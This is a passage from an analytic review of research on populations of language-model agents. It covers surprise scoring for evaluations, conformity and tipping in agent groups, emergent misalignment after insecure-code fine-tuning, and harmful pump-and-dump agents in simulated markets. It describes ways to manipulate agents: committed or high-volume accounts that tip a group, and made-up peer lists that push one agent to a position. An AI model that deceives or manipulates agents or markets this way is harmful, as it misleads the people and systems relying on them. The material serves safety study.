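The prediction was wrong, mainly because the wording of the experiment's claims favoured the correct answer less strongly than the wording of the calibration claims had. The test was also flawed, because the theory describes a discussion that goes on forever and the real ones stopped after eight rounds. When Fukushima simulated eight rounds under the theory's assumptions, 67% of groups just past the predicted boundary still reached the wrong consensus, so the theory would have failed this test near the boundary even if its assumptions had been right. Researchers can catch such problems by applying the cut-off to simulated data from the theory before the real runs.

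### Surprising to whom, and compared with what?

A phase is surprising when it differs from what a person, group or model predicted, so an evaluator who calls it surprising has to name the source of that prediction.

The most direct way to find out what people expect is to ask them before the runs and record their answers. Scientists often judge a result by how surprising it is, but they have had no systematic way to record what they believed before the study (DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt, 2019, *Predict science to improve science*). In expert elicitation, a researcher describes the set-up to a panel, lists possible outcomes, and asks each member to privately give a probability for each outcome.

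*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) studied 53,298 such forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effect sizes on average, but the average forecast still predicted the actual effect quite well. Experts in the relevant field did no better than other academics, and more confident forecasters did worse. Most of the forecasts were not about AI, but the results suggest using the average of a varied panel rather than the opinion of one confident specialist.

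If the panel gave an outcome the probability p, its surprise in bits is

−log₂(p).

An outcome that a panel gave a 50% chance scores 1 bit of surprise, the same as a coin landing heads. An outcome given a 2% chance scores 5.6 bits, about as surprising as five or six heads in a row. An outcome given a 0% chance would score infinity, so panels need a minimum allowed probability. A minimum of 0.1% caps the score at about 10 bits.

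The score also depends on how finely the panel divides up the outcomes. If the panel spreads its probability evenly over fifty outcomes, any result scores 5.6 bits, even though the panel considered no outcome more likely than another. One correction is to subtract the panel's expected score, −Σ p log₂(p). For the even spread, this is also 5.6 bits, so the corrected score is zero. If the panel instead gave 98% to one outcome and 2% to another, the expected score is only 0.14 bits, so the corrected score is 5.5 bits when the unlikely outcome happens.

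When experts on a panel disagree, an evaluator has to decide whose surprise to count. Suppose one expert gives an outcome 50% and another gives it 0.1%. Their average forecast is about 25%, which scores 2 bits of surprise, while the average of their separate scores is 5.5 bits. The lower figure suits an evaluator who wants to know whether anyone anticipated the outcome, and the higher one shows how much it would surprise a typical expert. If the first expert has no contact with the people who run the system, the higher figure is probably more useful.

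### Hindsight and missing forecasts

Forecasts have to come before the results because an outcome seems less surprising after someone has explained it. In an experiment in *Surprise* (2013), people who had to explain how a story turned out rated the outcome's surprise at 5.09 on average, compared with 5.56 among people who only answered comprehension questions. The same could easily happen with a sweep. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports, as a counterintuitive result, that the most sophisticated agents caused large overloads when a shared resource was very scarce. Simple arithmetic explains this, since the agents form groups that act alike, and the system is overloaded when those groups do not fit within its capacity. Once readers know the explanation, they can't easily tell what they would have predicted.

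A low forecast is different from a missing one. If the panel gave a 2% chance that fewer people would eat when half of them have assistants, and that happened, the outcome surprised the panel. If nobody asked the panel about it, there is no score, and a member might have worked it out by hand in a few minutes. Including a "something else" option helps, because if the panel gives that option 10% and an unlisted outcome occurs, the surprise is at least 3.3 bits.

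If researchers forgot to list an outcome in advance, they can still test how surprising it is by asking people who have not heard the result. The team that studied emergent misalignment did something similar. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that it then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions. Before releasing the first version of this work, the team mixed its real results into a long list of plausible ones and asked other researchers how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, according to team member Owain Evans, quoted in Boing Boing (2025). Including invented results makes it harder for people to claim that they knew all along. This method doesn't show that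 a result is robust, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) later found the effect sensitive to minor features of the training data.

### Using a simpler model as the forecaster

The expectation can come from a theoretical model instead of a panel. In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) used language models to simulate a car-rental market with 200 renters and six sellers. The sellers charged a low daily rate and made up the difference with fees. Half the renters then received an assistant that could help them avoid one of these fees. Economic theory predicts that sellers will respond by raising the daily rate for everyone, so that renters without assistants pay for the savings of those with them.

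Before the main runs, Huang and Xiao built a version that replaced the language models with fixed rules based on measured behaviour. They froze its forecasts and compared them with the results of 30 full markets. Amounts are in dollars per day, and ranges are 95% intervals.

| After sellers adapt | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Saving for people with assistants | 5.6 | 8.7 ± 1.4 |
| Extra cost for people without | 3.60 | 0.38 ± 0.94 |
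| Rise in the daily rate | 9.6 | 4.4 ± 1.8 |
| Share of lost fees that sellers recovered | 66% | 55% ± 31 points |

This was a good surprise. The sellers raised the daily rate by less than half the forecast amount, and they also lowered their fees, which helped people without assistants as well. The result is less surprising when compared with the simple model, which had already shown, before the main runs, that the extra cost could turn into a saving if the sellers held different beliefs about pricing. All the runs were needed to see the result, because the extra cost was 1.71 ± 1.61 in the first ten markets, an apparent burden on people without assistants, and −0.28 ± 1.14 in the next twenty.

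### A registered test on economies of Claude agents

*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) tests two predictions about small economies of agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Qian published the predictions, the cut-offs and the rule for the overall verdict before running the experiment.

One prediction was about how much an agent earns from what it knows. Three coin flips produce eight equally likely states of the world. Each agent sees some of the flips, in some cases through a faulty sensor, and gives a probability for every state. It bets its wealth in those proportions, and the agents that bet on the true state share the pool. An agent that sees one flip can rule out four states and bet twice as much on each of the others, so its wealth doubles every round relative to that of an agent that sees nothing. Qian predicted that for any two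 agents a and b,

G_a − G_b = I_a − I_b.

G is the expected increase per round in the natural logarithm of an agent's wealth. I is the information in the agent's stated probabilities, measured by how far they depart from one eighth each. Seeing one flip adds ln 2, or about 0.693, to I. The other agents' bets affect a and b equally, so their effects cancel out.

| Check | Cut-off fixed in advance | Result |
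|---|---|---|
| Gap in growth equals gap in information | Off by at most 0.05 | Held (0.046 at worst) |
| Each extra independent signal adds no more to a larger group than to a smaller one | Wrong by at most 0.03 | Held (0.019 at worst) |
| Two signals that are useless alone but decisive together gain value when combined | At least 0.347 | Held (0.621) |
| No group grows faster than the information in the flips allows | Over by at most 0.02 | Held (never over) |
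| Better-informed agents end up richer in a live market | 4 of 5 seeds | Held (4 of 5) |
| Agents with identical information end up equally rich | Within 10% in 4 of 5 seeds | Failed (2 of 4 usable seeds) |

The main formula's success is not very surprising, because the formula is true by definition if the stated probabilities are exactly right, and Qian calculated both sides of it from the same statements. The check therefore shows mainly that Claude Opus 4.8 reasons well about simple probabilities. The live market, in which agents placed bets for 40 rounds, is more informative. The best-informed agent ended up with at least 99.9% of the wealth in every seed. Qian had predicted the ordering, so this phase was expected. It would also be bad if these agents were managing people's savings.

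Two agents with the same information should stay equal, but this check failed because they often bet everything on their favoured states. If chance led one of them to bet differently from its twin and lose, it was permanently ruined.

Qian published the rules early and later amended them three times, each time before the runs that the change affected. One of the original cut-offs was mathematically impossible to meet. In the first attempt at the live market, the program could read only 36% of the bets and replaced the rest with even bets. This distorted the results, so Qian fixed the fault and ran that part again.

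The other prediction was about how a population responds to oversight. Twenty agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15. Position 0, where an overseer would want them, paid a bonus γ. A competing reward rose to a peak of 12g at position 12, and agents also earned a little for staying near others. Qian predicted that the population's misalignment, measured as its average distance from position 0, would be proportional to Vg/γ, where V is the variance of the agents' positions. If V stays the same, doubling the bonus should halve the misalignment.

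Qian ran eight seeds for each combination of three values of g and three of γ, 72 runs in total. The formula applies only while the agents stay spread out, so Qian had required V to be at least 5.31, a quarter of its value when agents scatter at random. The highest value in any run was 4.85, and the median was zero, so the registered verdict on this prediction was "cannot answer". The whole experiment received the same verdict because a pass required both predictions to succeed.

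The agents bunched together instead of spreading out. Whenever the bonus was larger than the peak of the competing reward, all twenty sat at position 0 in every measured round. When it was smaller, they nearly always gathered at or near the position where the competing reward peaked. Qian concludes that an intervention in such a population either switches it to another state or does nothing, so alignment may not rise gradually with oversight.

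This jump is surprising given Qian's smooth formula, but not given an even simpler rule, that each agent goes where the payoff is highest. That rule predicts the usual outcome at all nine settings, but not the three runs that ended close to position 0 even though the payoff was somewhat higher at the peak. All three runs used the same seed, so their outcome probably depended on something the seed determines, perhaps the starting positions.

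Qian's example of an intervention also compares changes of unequal size. With γ at 6 and g at 0.7, raising γ by 0.5 did not move the population towards position 0, while lowering g by 0.5 moved it there in all eight seeds. But raising γ adds only 0.5 to the bonus, while lowering g takes 6 off the competing peak.

### Does surprise have anything to do with danger?

One objection to searching for surprises is that they reflect the observer's ignorance. A badly informed panel would find more of them in the same sweep. Surprise can also disappear while the harm stays the same. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) uses measurements of a model's internal representations to examine whether emergent misalignment is unexpected given the original model. If someone had been able to predict the effect from those measurements, the harmful answers would have been just as harmful.

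This is correct about severity, and it is a good reason to judge harm separately. But people build safeguards against the failures they foresee. Suppose a familiar failure would do 100 units of damage, and a safeguard prevents 90% of it, leaving 10. An unforeseen failure would do only 30 units, but with no safeguard all 30 remain, three times as much as from the familiar one. The evaluator should therefore probably spend the next week on the unforeseen failure.

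Surprise is only a rough guide to whether a safeguard is missing. People foresee many failures and do nothing about them, because the safeguard is expensive or is somebody else's job. General protections, such as spending limits and off switches, can stop failures that nobody foresaw. Evaluators who can check directly whether a safeguard exists and works at the settings in question should do so, and rely less on the surprise score. The score also depends on who is on the panel. A phase that surprises academic economists may be routine for the engineers who run a marketplace, and they may already have a fix. A phase that surprises the engineers is more worrying, because they would have had to build the fix.

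## When do language models in a group settle on a position they would not otherwise reach?

A language model that favours one side of a question may still choose the other when enough of its peers already hold it. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, mapped the conditions under which a whole group adopts the side its members don't favour and gets stuck there. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Most pairs were political, such as open or closed borders, and six were trivial, such as pizza or pasta.

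In the main runs, all 50 agents used the same model and each held one of the two opinions. At each step, the program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the other 49 with their current opinions, and asked it which opinion to support. The prompt contained no arguments, no reward for agreeing, and no reminder of the agent's own previous answer. The program also gave the agents new random names and reshuffled the list every time, so an agent had little information except the two opinions and how many agents supported each.

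The order parameter, m, is the balance of opinion. It equals the first opinion's share of the group minus the second's, and runs from −1 to +1.

Whether a group can get stuck on a position it would not reach from an even split depends on both the model and the question. De Marzo and colleagues ran groups 25 times from each of seven starting balances. When agents running Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", evenly split groups always moved to self-identification. When 35 of the 50 agents started on biological sex classification (m = −0.4), some runs ended on each side. When 45 started there (m = −0.8), nearly every run ended there. Gemma groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels always returned to renewable energy, whatever the starting balance. On the gender question, groups running Llama 3.1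 8B, a smaller model from Meta, always returned to self-identification.

### Conformity and bias

To explain the difference, De Marzo and colleagues measured how often an agent chose the first opinion at each value of m. One formula fitted almost every combination of model and opinion pair:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1, and β measures conformity. Suppose there is no bias and 60% of the group supports the first opinion. At β = 0, an agent is equally likely to choose either opinion. At β = 1, it chooses the first opinion 60% of the time, matching the group. At β = 2 it does so 69% of the time, and at β = 3, 77%. When β is above 1, agents exaggerate a small majority, which can then grow into a large one.

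The number h measures bias in the same units as m. A bias of 0.1 towards the first opinion has the same effect on an agent as two or three of the 50 agents switching to that opinion.

Physicists already had a theory for this formula, because it also describes the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which every atom influences all the others equally.

### Deriving the boundary

Once a group has settled, the share of agents who choose the first opinion must equal the share who already hold it. The second share is (1 + m)/2, so (1 + m)/2 = P(m), which simplifies to

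m = tanh[β(m + h)].

If we plot each side against m, the left side is a straight line with slope 1 and the right side is an S-shaped curve. When the bias is positive, the line and the curve always cross once near m = +1, where most agents hold the opinion they favour. If conformity is strong enough and the bias is small enough, they cross twice more at negative values of m. The lowest crossing is a second settled state, in which most agents hold the opinion they are biased against, and the middle crossing is the tipping point between the two settled states.

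As the bias increases, the two lower crossings move together, merge and disappear. At the moment they merge, the curve only touches the line, so both have slope 1. The slope of the curve is β(1 − tanh²[β(m + h)]), which is β(1 − m²) wherever the curve meets the line. Setting this equal to 1 gives

m = −√(1 − 1/β).

This has a solution at a negative m only when β is greater than 1. The equation for a settled group also gives h = artanh(m)/β − m, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Substituting the value of m gives the boundary:

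h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

A group can get stuck on the opinion it is biased against if its bias, in either direction, is smaller than h_c. De Marzo and colleagues call this range of biases the metastable region. The last column of the table shows how often an agent with a bias of exactly h_c would choose its favoured opinion if the other agents were evenly split.

| Conformity β | Boundary bias h_c | Chance of choosing the favoured opinion |
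|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.138 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.266 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.434 | 93% |

In a group of 50 agents with β = 2 and a bias of 0.1, which is below the boundary, the tipping point is at m = −0.2. If more than 30 agents start on the disfavoured side, the group will usually end up with about 48 there. With a bias of 0.4, which is above the boundary, the group drifts back until nearly everyone holds the favoured opinion, even if all 50 start on the disfavoured side.

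The individual agents in these two groups behave fairly similarly. When all the others hold the disfavoured opinion, an agent chooses the favoured one 2.7% of the time in the first group and 8.3% in the second. But each agent that switches makes it easier for the next to follow, and switching is frequent enough to bring everyone back to the favoured opinion only in the second group.

The theory assumes an infinitely large group. In a finite group, a run of chance choices will eventually carry the group back past the tipping point, but the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of agents. In the first example, increasing the group from 20 agents to 50 makes the wait roughly a hundred times as long.

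### How common is the metastable region?

More than 60% of the opinion pairs were in the metastable region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues ran the last two, both small models, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. These shares may not apply to larger models or to agents that reason before they answer.

To test the boundary, the researchers picked 20 random opinion pairs for each of the nine models and ran each pair ten times from a start of 0.9 against the bias, 1,800 runs in total. The boundary correctly separated the pairs whose groups stayed stuck from those whose groups returned. This is good evidence that single answers can predict a group's behaviour in this experiment. The result is also roughly what one should expect, because these agents have no memory and see only a list of opinions. If the formula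 describes their individual choices well, the group is unlikely to behave differently.

The wording of the prompt matters near the boundary. De Marzo and colleagues tried five wordings on three models. The curve was S-shaped in every case, but conformity and bias changed enough that some pairs could get stuck under one wording and not another. The percentages above therefore apply to only one prompt.

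De Marzo and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as models improve, because more capable models tended to conform more. In three model families, the larger version usually had a higher β than the smaller one, although the difference was pronounced only for Qwen2.5. Other evidence is mixed. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reviews a study by Weng and colleagues in which all eleven models conformed but the larger ones were more independent. It also cites work showing that larger models agree more with their users, but this may not be the same tendency as agreeing with 49 other agents, so it seems too early to predict a trend.

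### Adding agents that never change their opinion

Agents that always support one opinion can also move a group to a position it keeps after they are removed. In one experiment by De Marzo and colleagues, 35 of these stubborn agents joined 50 ordinary Gemma agents that had settled on gender self-identification. The ordinary agents moved to the other opinion and stayed there after the stubborn ones left. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, the group returned to renewable energy once the stubborn agents were gone, even when there had been 225 of them.

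The theory also predicts how many stubborn agents it takes. Let z be the number of stubborn agents per ordinary agent, all of them arguing against the group's bias. Rearranging De Marzo and colleagues' equation shows that the ordinary agents then behave like a group with conformity β/(1 + z) and bias h(1 + z) − z. The stubborn agents dilute the influence that the ordinary ones have on each other, and they push in one direction. The group tips when

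z − h(1 + z) > h_c,

with h_c calculated at the reduced conformity. For β = 3 and h = 0.1, this happens at z = 0.43, or 22 stubborn agents for 50 ordinary ones. The group then stays where it is after they leave, because a bias of 0.1 is well below the boundary of 0.434. Tipping it back takes only 12 stubborn agents, since the bias now helps them.

De Marzo and colleagues say that for pairs deep in the metastable region, stubborn agents amounting to less than 10% can sometimes tip a group of 50 or more. But their formula suggests that the threshold falls below 10% only when β is about 1.5 or less, where conformity is barely strong enough to hold a group together. Strong conformity makes a group harder to tip and also harder to bring back. At β = 3, overturning a favoured opinion takes at least 16 stubborn agents for 50 ordinary ones, even if the bias is close to zero.

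They also ran a hysteresis test on the number of stubborn agents. The group followed a different path when the number rose than when it fell, and groups switched close to the predicted points. However, the program allowed only 50 steps for the group to adjust after each change. If a step means one agent's update, as it does elsewhere in the paper, each agent answered about once per setting on average. Part of the difference between the two paths could then be due to groups that had not finished adjusting. The experiment in which the stubborn agents were removed altogether is better evidence that the change lasts.

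An attacker may not need many agents. Each agent responds to the opinions it sees, so a few accounts that post far more than everyone else can look like a majority. De Marzo and colleagues add that, even without a group, someone could get a single agent to support a position it would otherwise reject by showing it a made-up list of peers.

### What does "misaligned" mean here?

De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it settles on the opposite of the opinion it reaches from an even split. This compares the group with its own usual behaviour, so neither opinion has to be wrong. A group stuck on pasta when it would normally choose pizza counts as misaligned. If a model were biased towards a harmful opinion, a group that settled on the opposite, better opinion would also count as misaligned.

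The paper also makes the much stronger claim that a tipped population would systematically deviate from human values. People disagree about most of the political pairs, so for those the experiment can identify a phase, in the previous section's sense, but cannot show which of the two states is closer to human values.

The phrase "individually aligned" can describe agents with either a mild or a strong preference. For every pair in the metastable region at β = 2, an agent facing an even split would choose its favoured opinion less than about 74% of the time, so the group is overriding a fairly mild preference. At β = 3, the figure can be as high as 93%, so a strongly conforming group can get stuck on an opinion that its members would almost always reject when the others are evenly divided. This seems the more serious case for safety.

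Questions with correct answers let researchers check whether a group settles on the right position. In *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), groups that mixed three models got 60–66% of answers right on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, while their best member got 71–77%. The groups also did worse than their best member on a set of science questions. The paper's simplified model has a tipping point, as De Marzo and colleagues' groups do. The group moves to the truth if the share of agents with the correct answer starts above that point, and away from the truth if it starts below.

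Discussion can still improve a group's answers. When El and colleagues had agents exchange reasons about maths problems, majorities that started out wrong switched to the correct answer more often than the reverse, and accuracy improved on average. Agents with the correct answer also had more influence. A group can improve in this way and still do worse than its best member. On political statements, where the agents had no correct answer to converge on, the groups often shifted towards the political right.

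An agent that sees only a list of names and opinions, as in the sweep by De Marzo and colleagues, cannot tell a well-informed majority from a mistaken one. A useful follow-up would repeat the sweep with questions that have correct answers and let the agents give reasons in half of the runs.

### Does a larger group get stuck more easily?

The work on conformity began with a study of coordination, first posted in 2024. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) tested whether agents could agree on one of two options when they had no reason to prefer either. The options were the letters k and z, and the program swapped their roles at random to cancel out any bias. With h = 0, the theory predicts that a lasting majority forms only when β is above 1. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude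 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

Full agreement requires more than a lasting majority. When everyone else agrees, an agent still dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents therefore has about Ne^(−2β) dissenters at any time, and this is less than one only if

β > ½ ln N.

The threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Conformity also weakened in most models as the group grew, so each had a size beyond which full agreement became very unlikely. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

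De Marzo and colleagues found a different pattern in their 2026 experiments with three newer models. As group size grew from 20 to 500, conformity stayed about the same or rose slightly, while bias tended to shrink. Both changes move an opinion pair deeper into the metastable region. But they tested only three pairs at these sizes, and the opinions had meanings, unlike k and z. It isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the options.

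*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studied groups in which no agent sees the whole population. Two agents meet at random, and each names one of two words, such as "her" or "his". Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. Because only 1,365 memories are possible, the researchers could replace the model with a lookup table and simulate thousands of agents.

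In tests of four models on eleven pairs of words, interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that agents already had, or create one where they had none. Testing one agent would not have predicted some of these outcomes. For example, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The four models had nearly identical individual preferences between "her" and "his", yet Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" and GPT and Llama groups on "his".

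Larger groups were more predictable. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was as small as 2 agents for one pair of words with Llama and about 10,000 for another pair with Qwen.

Averaging explains why larger groups have a stronger preference, but not why the preference reverses. If each agent has a 55% chance of choosing the favoured word first, the other word will have an early majority 41% of the time among 5 agents, 16% among 101, and less than 0.1% among 1,001. A reversal depends on how agents respond to a mixture of past meetings, and testing agents with an empty memory doesn't show this.

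These results are compatible, because in both cases chance matters less in a larger group. Flint and colleagues' agents start with empty memories, so a large group reliably reaches its usual answer. De Marzo and colleagues' groups also reach their usual answer from an even split, and get stuck only when most agents start on the other side. A larger group is therefore less likely to depart from its usual answer by chance, but it is also less likely to escape if it starts on the wrong side of a tipping point.

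Any sweep of this kind should therefore vary group size. In a City St George's press release, Flint says current tests may miss risks that appear only at particular population sizes, because nobody thought to vary the size.

### Limited views, more options and memory

Real agents will rarely see everyone else's opinions, and the formula P(m) assumes that only the proportion of supporters matters. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tested this assumption with agents that decide whether to share a political post. Even when the proportion of contacts who had shared the post stayed at 20%, the number of contacts greatly affected the agent's decision. The agent shared the post at most 1% of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had done so, and between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had.

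A formula that ignores the number of contacts therefore mispredicted how far posts would spread, especially on networks where some agents have many more contacts than others. Baumann and Starnini got accurate predictions once they measured the response separately for each number of contacts. Their experiment also differs from De Marzo and colleagues' in that agents cannot take back a post and the prompt asked them to maximise engagement. Even so, conformity measured in a group of 50 should not be assumed to hold for an agent with five contacts.

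De Nobili's agents saw only four neighbours, so the comparison is rough. But De Nobili also tested Llama 3.1 8B, and the two formulas have the same form, so the results can be plotted on the same map. At the lowest sampling temperature, they correspond to a conformity of about 1.4 and a bias of about 2. The boundary at that conformity is a bias of only 0.11, so these agents were far from the metastable region. This may be partly because they saw fewer neighbours, but the choice of words probably matters too. The agents chose between "yes" and "no", and De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia had found that models strongly prefer "yes".

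The network also affects how many committed agents an attacker needs. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, repeated the word game on networks of 10,000 agents. On the most unequal network, overturning an established word typically took 3% of the population if the committed agents had the most contacts, 16% if they were placed at random, and 35% if they had the fewest. For most of the models, an established word was easier to overturn on a network than in a population where any agent could meet any other. A sweep that lets all agents meet could therefore underestimate a group's vulnerability.

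Offering only two options simplifies the problem in another way. De Marzo and colleagues' agents could not abstain or propose a compromise, and the program ignored any other answer and left the agent's opinion unchanged. With more options, a group that resists a direct push from A to B may still move from A to C and then from C to B. *Indirect tipping* found such routes in populations of language models, although they were uncommon, and a boundary calculated for two opinions does not account for them.

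The lack of memory could make it easier or harder for a group to recover from an attack. An agent that remembers defending an opinion might hold on to it, which would make the group harder to sway and harder to bring back. But memory can also preserve evidence of how the group behaved before the attack. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026), agents met in pairs and remembered only a few recent meetings, and their average behaviour moved back towards its original level once the committed agents had gone. A temporary attack may therefore do lasting damage in one population and only temporary damage in another, even if both look equally compromised during the attack.

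## How many harmful agents does it take to break a simulated market?

The stubborn agents in the opinion experiments only repeated one opinion, but the harmful agents that Zhang and colleagues simulated in *WolfSociety* try to profit. They buy an asset, talk it up so that others buy it too, and then sell. The researchers wanted to know whether breaking a market takes a fixed number of these agents or a fixed share of its members. Five agents make up 5% of a market of 100, but 5% of a market of 2,000 is 100 agents.

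Each run lasts 30 days. Each day, agents get private hints about the assets, read messages from their contacts, send their own, trade, and see how the market has moved. Agents have eight contacts on average, in a scale-free network where most have few and a small number have very many. Ordinary agents have one of five roles, such as risk-averse or trend-following, in the same proportions at every market size. Nearly all agents follow written rules. Language models control at most five agents in a market of 100 and ten in a market of 2,000, and they make a new plan only every five days. The main sweep covered 42 combinations of market size and harmful share, with twelve seeds each, and its language-model calls cost $1.62.

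Zhang and colleagues defined a collapse in advance, using three daily measurements: the reach q of the harmful messages, the distortion d of the price, and the stress L on liquidity (how hard it has become to trade without moving the price). The severity of a day is

S = min{q/0.55, max(d/0.21, L/0.85)},

and a run counts as a collapse if S reaches 1 on any day. The market has to be in trouble and the messages have to have spread widely. If the price distortion is twice its cut-off but q is only 0.44, the severity is 0.8 and the run doesn't count.

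### A smaller share but a larger number

The steep rise in collapses described earlier can happen over a very narrow range. In a market of 200 agents, the probability of collapse went from 10% to 90% while the share of harmful agents rose by 1.3 percentage points. The table gives the share at which half the runs collapsed.

| Agents in the market | Harmful share at the boundary | Harmful agents at the boundary |
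|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7% | 4.7 |
| 200 | 3.6% | 7.2 |
| 300 | 3.7% | 11.0 |
| 500 | 3.4% | 17.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.0% | 30.0 |
| 2,000 | 2.2% | 44.0 |

So neither the number nor the share is fixed. The exponent of 0.222 quoted earlier comes from fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the first two columns, which gives

α_c ∝ N^(−0.222),

where α_c is the share at the boundary and N is the size of the market. The number of harmful agents is Nα_c, so it grows as N^0.778. Each time the market doubles, the share needed for a collapse falls by about 14% and the number needed rises by about 71%.

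The exponent depends heavily on the largest market and drops to 0.176 without it. In a market of a million agents, the original fit would put the boundary at about 6,000 harmful agents and the fit without that market at about 8,800, so neither is much use that far outside the tested range. The exponent also depends on the choice of cut-offs. Loosening all three by 10% gives 0.268, and loosening them by 20% gives 0.155.

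The boundaries for the two largest markets are also fragile. Each lies exactly at the highest share tested for that market size, so exactly six of the twelve runs at that share collapsed. With one fewer collapse, that market would have had no boundary to report. Six collapses in twelve runs are compatible with a true collapse rate anywhere from 21% to 79%. This also explains why so many of the bootstrap draws discussed earlier were incomplete. If six of twelve runs collapsed, a redrawn set has at least six collapses 61% of the time. Two such markets, if independent, would both reach six collapses in about 38% of draws, and 37% of the actual draws were complete.

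The direction of the trend seems more reliable than the exponent, because the boundary is much higher for 100 agents than for any other population size. But the boundary hardly changes between 200 and 500 agents, and a few different results at 2,000 agents would flatten the curve further.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran a much simpler model of contagion, in which an agent becomes active once enough of its contacts are active. They report an exponent of 0.692, but at every size the boundary they give is exactly half the lowest non-zero share of harmful agents they tested. If no run collapses without harmful agents and every run collapses at that lowest share, a straight line between the two points reaches a 50% collapse rate exactly halfway. The 0.692 therefore reflects how the researchers spaced their settings, and the simple model's real boundary could be anywhere below the lowest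 non-zero share tested.

### The same few agents in a larger market

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the number of harmful agents K fixed, at values from 1 to 12, and changed the size of the market around them. They fitted the highest severity R in each run with

log R = a + b_N log N + b_K log K.

In the settings where fewer than half the runs collapsed, the estimates were b_N = −0.894 and b_K = 1.683. Doubling the size of the market while keeping the number of harmful agents fixed reduces severity by about 46%. Doubling the number of harmful agents in the same market multiplies severity by about 3.2.

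The first effect is probably mostly dilution. Five harmful agents with eight contacts each can write to 40 agents directly, which is 40% of a market of 100 but 2% of a market of 2,000. Other agents pass the messages on, but the spread starts from a smaller share of the larger market.

A larger market might also have more money in it to absorb harmful trades. To test this, Zhang and colleagues reran the experiment with total liquidity held constant, growing with the square root of the market's size, and growing in proportion to it. The estimates of b_N were −0.76, −0.81 and −0.82, respectively. Severity fell about as fast with market size when liquidity was constant, so the extra money can't be the main reason it falls.

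A fixed number of harmful agents does less damage in a larger market, yet a smaller share of them is enough to break it. Both results follow from b_K being larger than b_N in size. Doubling both the market and the number of harmful agents keeps the share the same but multiplies the severity by 3.2 × 0.54, or about 1.7. A given share therefore does more harm in a larger market, so a smaller share can cause a collapse.

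With R set to 1, the fitted formula predicts that the boundary share falls as N^(−0.47). The observed share also falls, but the predicted exponent is about twice as steep as the observed one. Zhang and colleagues also predicted the boundary at each size from the fixed-number runs at the other five sizes. These predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, while assuming the same boundary at every size would have been off by a factor of about 1.24. The fixed-number runs therefore help explain why the share falls, but are a poor guide to how much it falls.

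It is still unclear why the same share of harmful agents does more harm in a larger market. One possibility is that the best-connected agents in a large scale-free network have more contacts than those in a small one, so a message that reaches them spreads further. Zhang and colleagues estimated the combined effect of market size without separating its causes.

### Why did more contacts matter and conformity hardly at all?

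Zhang and colleagues then changed how agents interact in markets of 300 and 1,000 agents, and averaged the shift in the boundary across the two sizes. Doubling the average number of links lowered the boundary by 1.7 percentage points. In the main sweep, the boundaries for these sizes average about 3.3%, so doubling the links roughly halves the number of harmful agents needed to break the market. This is about what one would expect if the outcome depends on how many agents hear directly from a harmful agent.

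Increasing conformity raised the boundary by only 0.3 points. Changing how much an agent can read, or how consistently it acts on its evidence, had similarly small effects, and the intervals for all three effects included zero. Higher conformity did change what agents acted on. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the information behind an agent's actions came from messages rather than private hints, and high conformity raised the messages' share by about 18 percentage points.

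Increasing all four properties together lowered the boundary by 1.8 points, barely more than adding links alone did. Decreasing all four raised it by 4.6 points, but this doesn't show which of the decreases caused the rise.

Two further tests suggest that the spread of messages is the main cause. In one, agents saw prices from a parallel market with no manipulation, so they could not react to the damage already done. The boundary stayed at 4.29% for 300 agents and fell from 2.75% to 2.67% for 1,000. In the other, harmful messages could reach only the sender's direct contacts, and the collapse rate never reached 50%. This second result is unsurprising, because a market of 300 had only 15 harmful agents at the highest share in the main sweep. With eight contacts each, they could reach at most 120 agents, or 40% of the market, which is below the 55% cut-off for reach.

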